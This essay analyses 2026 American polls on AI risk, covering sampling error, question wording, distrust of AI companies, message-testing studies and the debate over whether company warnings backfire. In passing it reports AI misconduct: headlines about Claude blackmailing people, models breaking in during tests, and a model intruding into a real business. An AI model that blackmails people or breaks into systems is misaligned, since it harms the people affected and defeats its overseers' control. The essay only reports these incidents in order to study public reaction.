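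The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Ipsos ran at least two polls for Reuters in August, one of 1,215 adults on 21–24 August (Ipsos (2026)) and one of 1,167 on 28–31 August (Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026)). Using the larger August sample, the margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = 3.8 percentage points

The smaller sample also gives 3.8. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, and pollsters' weighting widens this range a little. The rise may be real, but these two polls do not establish it. Each poll would need about 4,100 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of three points.

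A record high is also weak evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters and Ipsos had asked the question once a month and opinion had never changed, the September reading would still have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

Even a clear rise could not have reflected public reaction to some of the autumn's biggest decisions. Interviewing ended on the day OpenAI began its second training pause, several days before the company announced it, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came later still.

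The September poll is better evidence that people had heard about the companies. In it, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even if the true figure was much smaller, a large audience had heard an argument that was until recently confined to specialists.

### The longer record

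Quinnipiac University has asked a similar question over a longer period, asking whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it at 53% on 30 September.

| Quinnipiac poll released | Share expecting more harm than good | What had happened since the previous poll |
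|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | |
| March 2026 | 55% | The Claude blackmail headlines, and Anthropic's dropping of its general promise to pause |
| September 2026 | 53% | The withholding of Mythos, the break-ins during tests, and the first calls for a slowdown |

Sampling error can't explain the 11-point rise, since even with only 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be a little over four points. But the rise came before the most dramatic company decisions, and the figure barely moved during the six months when those decisions filled the news. This is fairly strong evidence against the decisions having a large, lasting effect on general attitudes. It does not rule out an effect on fear of catastrophe, because the poll question is about daily life.

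Other pollsters found pessimism before the summer. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* found that more Americans expected a negative than a positive impact over the next 20 years. In June, 73% told Reuters and Ipsos they worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. The June poll had 4,531 respondents, so the five-point rise is probably real, but it is small given that AI went from a novelty to something 40% of Americans used regularly over those three years.

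Worry about jobs plausibly explains at least some of the pessimism. In the June poll, 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. That share was similar across ages and education levels, which we would not expect if the worry came mainly from people who read about safety policies.

We know less about whether fear of an AI catastrophe grew. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In August 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. We can't read these figures as a rising trend because the three polls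 asked different questions. Someone who expects AI to have uncontrollable effects on jobs, for example, could agree with the Ipsos statement without believing that AI could threaten civilisation or human survival.

### Why the autumn polls differ

Five national polls covered AI within about six weeks, including those by Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but more pessimistic than optimistic overall. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported the AP-NORC result on 8 October. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported the last of the five, by ABC,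 *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, on 21 October.

| Subject | Poll | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Reuters/Ipsos | Negative or positive for society, or unsure | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Overall effect | Quinnipiac | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% harm, 34% good |
| Overall effect | ABC/Post/Ipsos | Bad or good for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
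| Survival | Quinnipiac | Degrees of concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Survival | ABC/Post/Ipsos | How high the risk of human extinction is | 33% high |
| Pace | Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down would be good or bad, or unsure | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Pace | Quinnipiac | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
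| Pace | AP-NORC | A judgement of AI's speed | 64% too fast |

The negative share is 18 points higher in the ABC poll than in the Reuters poll, and the positive share is 31 points higher. Most of the gap probably arises because half of Reuters' respondents took no side, while almost nobody did so in the ABC poll. People with no firm view seem to lean slightly towards "good" when they have to choose. The questions also differ. Someone who doubts that AI has done much to society so far may still think it a bad thing.

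The ABC answers are also milder than they first appear. Only 17% of Americans called AI "extremely" bad for society, and 2% called it "extremely" good. Another 40% thought it was bad, but less strongly, and 40% thought it was good, but less strongly.

Wording matters even more for questions about extinction. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that something could "potentially" happen. A person who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably say yes, and then tell ABC that the risk isn't high. The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" is close to ABC's 33%. About a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and about another third are uneasy about it.

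In every poll that asked about slowing AI development, far more people favoured it than opposed it. Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping is compatible with the CBS headline, since most people in both polls preferred something less drastic. None of the polls measured how much people would give up for a slowdown. Quinnipiac came closest with a question about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". It found 86% in favour, but the question included no cost to the respondent, such as higher prices or a weaker economy.

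### Fear of AI and distrust of its developers

A person can fear AI and still trust the people building it, while someone else may dismiss talk of extinction but be sure that AI companies will lie about everything. A company's decision can also increase both fear and trust. By withholding Mythos, Anthropic could have convinced the same reader that AI was more dangerous and that Anthropic was more responsible.

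Distrust was more widespread than intense fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", while 3% had a lot. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. By then, the companies had been publishing frameworks and system cards for years, and two of their chief executives had just called for a slower pace. These steps had clearly not won over most of the public, but without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether they had helped.

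Some of this distrust isn't specific to AI. In May, 63% of Americans had an unfavourable view of the House of Representatives, according to Ipsos. A pollster would need to ask about the leaders of banks, drug companies and AI companies in the same survey to find out how much of the distrust AI developers have earned for themselves.

When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A restricted release addresses misuse by limiting who can use the model. It does little about autonomous agents, and it requires people to trust whoever still has access.

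In the ABC poll, more people rated hacking as a high danger (73%) than any other risk. Jobs came next at 65%, and extinction was much lower. This ranking could reflect news coverage, since the year's biggest stories about AI companies had involved hacking, or people's familiarity with hacking, which has been a common crime for decades. Results from an earlier poll that asked the same question could help separate the two explanations.

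Only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, compared with 40% of Democrats, and President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Some people may therefore judge a company's warning partly by which politicians repeat it. In the same poll, Americans were almost evenly split over whether AI was good for them personally, so many who think AI is bad for society seem content with their own use of it.

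### Experiments on messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people who read headlines about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms that AI already causes, which remained the greater concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their experiments, which randomly assigned about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different kinds of headlines about AI and then asked about their concerns. Some researchers and campaigners have long worried that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

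This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in a person's mind, at least just after they read a few headlines. The worries may still compete for limited space and time elsewhere, such as on a newspaper's front page or in a committee's hearings. A committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence has fewer left for discrimination in hiring. Experiments on individual readers can't detect that kind of crowding out.

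A separate question is which dangers make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

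The method, maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose, but it doesn't measure how well any message works. If we score a message by how often people pick it as best minus how often they pick it as worst, the scores must average about zero, because every question produces one of each. We therefore can't infer from a theme's rank whether it persuades many people or hardly anybody. The survey had no control group that saw no message, and it did not measure whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a representative.

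The averages are also fragile because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled down its theme's average, which was about zero without it. Existential risk did badly with nearly every group, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer an explanation that their survey did not test. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These claims come from earlier psychological research on other subjects. A message about extinction might do badly for these reasons, or because people think extinction is unlikely or can't see how a petition would prevent it. The focus groups also complicate the advice about jobs, since participants cared about losing work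 but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

A randomised trial in Britain supports part of the ranking. In its March 2026 study, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100, so its low rank is consistent across two countries and two methods. Jobs scored only 58, so the trial does not support their high rank.

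Neither study included a message about something a company had done. This omission is important because the theory in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that such news might work better than a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to vivid examples that have already happened. A model breaking into a real business is such an example, though the victim is a company most people have never heard of.

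### What the news covered

Public argument about AI risk may have moved from hypothetical dangers to company conduct, but memorable headlines can't show that coverage as a whole has changed. To check, researchers would have to randomly sample articles from each year and have several people independently record what prompted each one, such as a forecast, a warning, a product launch or an incident.

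Earlier work suggests that AI news was already more about companies than philosophy by 2018. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A general shift from philosophy to companies after 2023 is therefore less plausible than a narrower change, in which articles about AI risk may have come to rely more on what companies do. The 2018 study did not measure that.

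Search data give a rough idea of what caught the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. This looks like a focusing event, with an identifiable victim and a product that many families had at home. But people who care about an issue may not search for it in those words, and the data can't show what the searchers concluded.

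### Whether candour backfires

Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that a company that admits its products are dangerous may frighten people without earning their trust. She reports that by the 1930s airlines avoided any hint of danger in their advertisements, including pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats. A bomb then destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, and the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe".

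Gioino thinks Anthropic is making a similar mistake. The company ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. She argues that engineers, investors and business customers may see such warnings as a sign of diligence, but the general public takes them to mean that the whole industry is unsafe. She cites polls in which opinion of AI had worsened.

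The airline comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because Pan Am reassured people about a danger rather than admitting it, and events then contradicted the company. Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertisements because passengers can rely on governments to license aircraft, investigate crashes and publish the findings. No comparable system covered AI developers in 2026, so a company that stopped talking about danger would often have left the public with no other source of information about it.

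The timing of the polls also doesn't fit the idea that warnings alone turned people against AI. AI executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes to AI then improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most of all among young adults. We would expect warnings alone to have caused a decline sooner, although a warning may have more effect once people use AI and see it in the news every day.

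Gioino reports that Amodei wrote on X that negative views of AI came from the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases, and not from executives talking about risk. Amodei has reason to prefer this explanation, since it clears him of responsibility, and neither it nor Gioino's has been tested directly. The worry about jobs suggests that both may be giving too much weight to what executives say.

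Research in other fields shows that candour can work against a speaker's goal and still build trust. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, described in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. People who read a clear account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more than people who read vague reassurance did. A pollster who asked only about the vaccine would have missed this difference in trust and concluded that honesty had backfired.

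In psychologists' studies of "stealing thunder", people usually judge an organisation as more credible when it reveals its own crisis than when somebody else does. By that reasoning, Anthropic should have lost less trust over its break-ins than Google, which confirmed its own only after a newspaper asked. Nobody seems to have polled the public on this, and many people may not know which company came forward unprompted.

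AI developers may gain less from candour than a health authority does. They start with very little trust, and their warnings can sound like boasts, as with GPT-2 and Mythos, in a way that admitting a mistake doesn't. Experiments on vaccines don't test that difference.

Researchers could test how company announcements affect public opinion at modest cost. They could show one group a company's announcement that its model is too dangerous to release, a second group the same finding from a government laboratory, a third an admission that the company missed a warning, and a fourth an ordinary product story. Everyone would then answer one question about the danger of AI and another about trust in the company. If baseline trust were the 24% that Quinnipiac found, about 1,200 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups. The study would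 need around 4,900 people, not many more than Reuters and Ipsos surveyed in June 2026.
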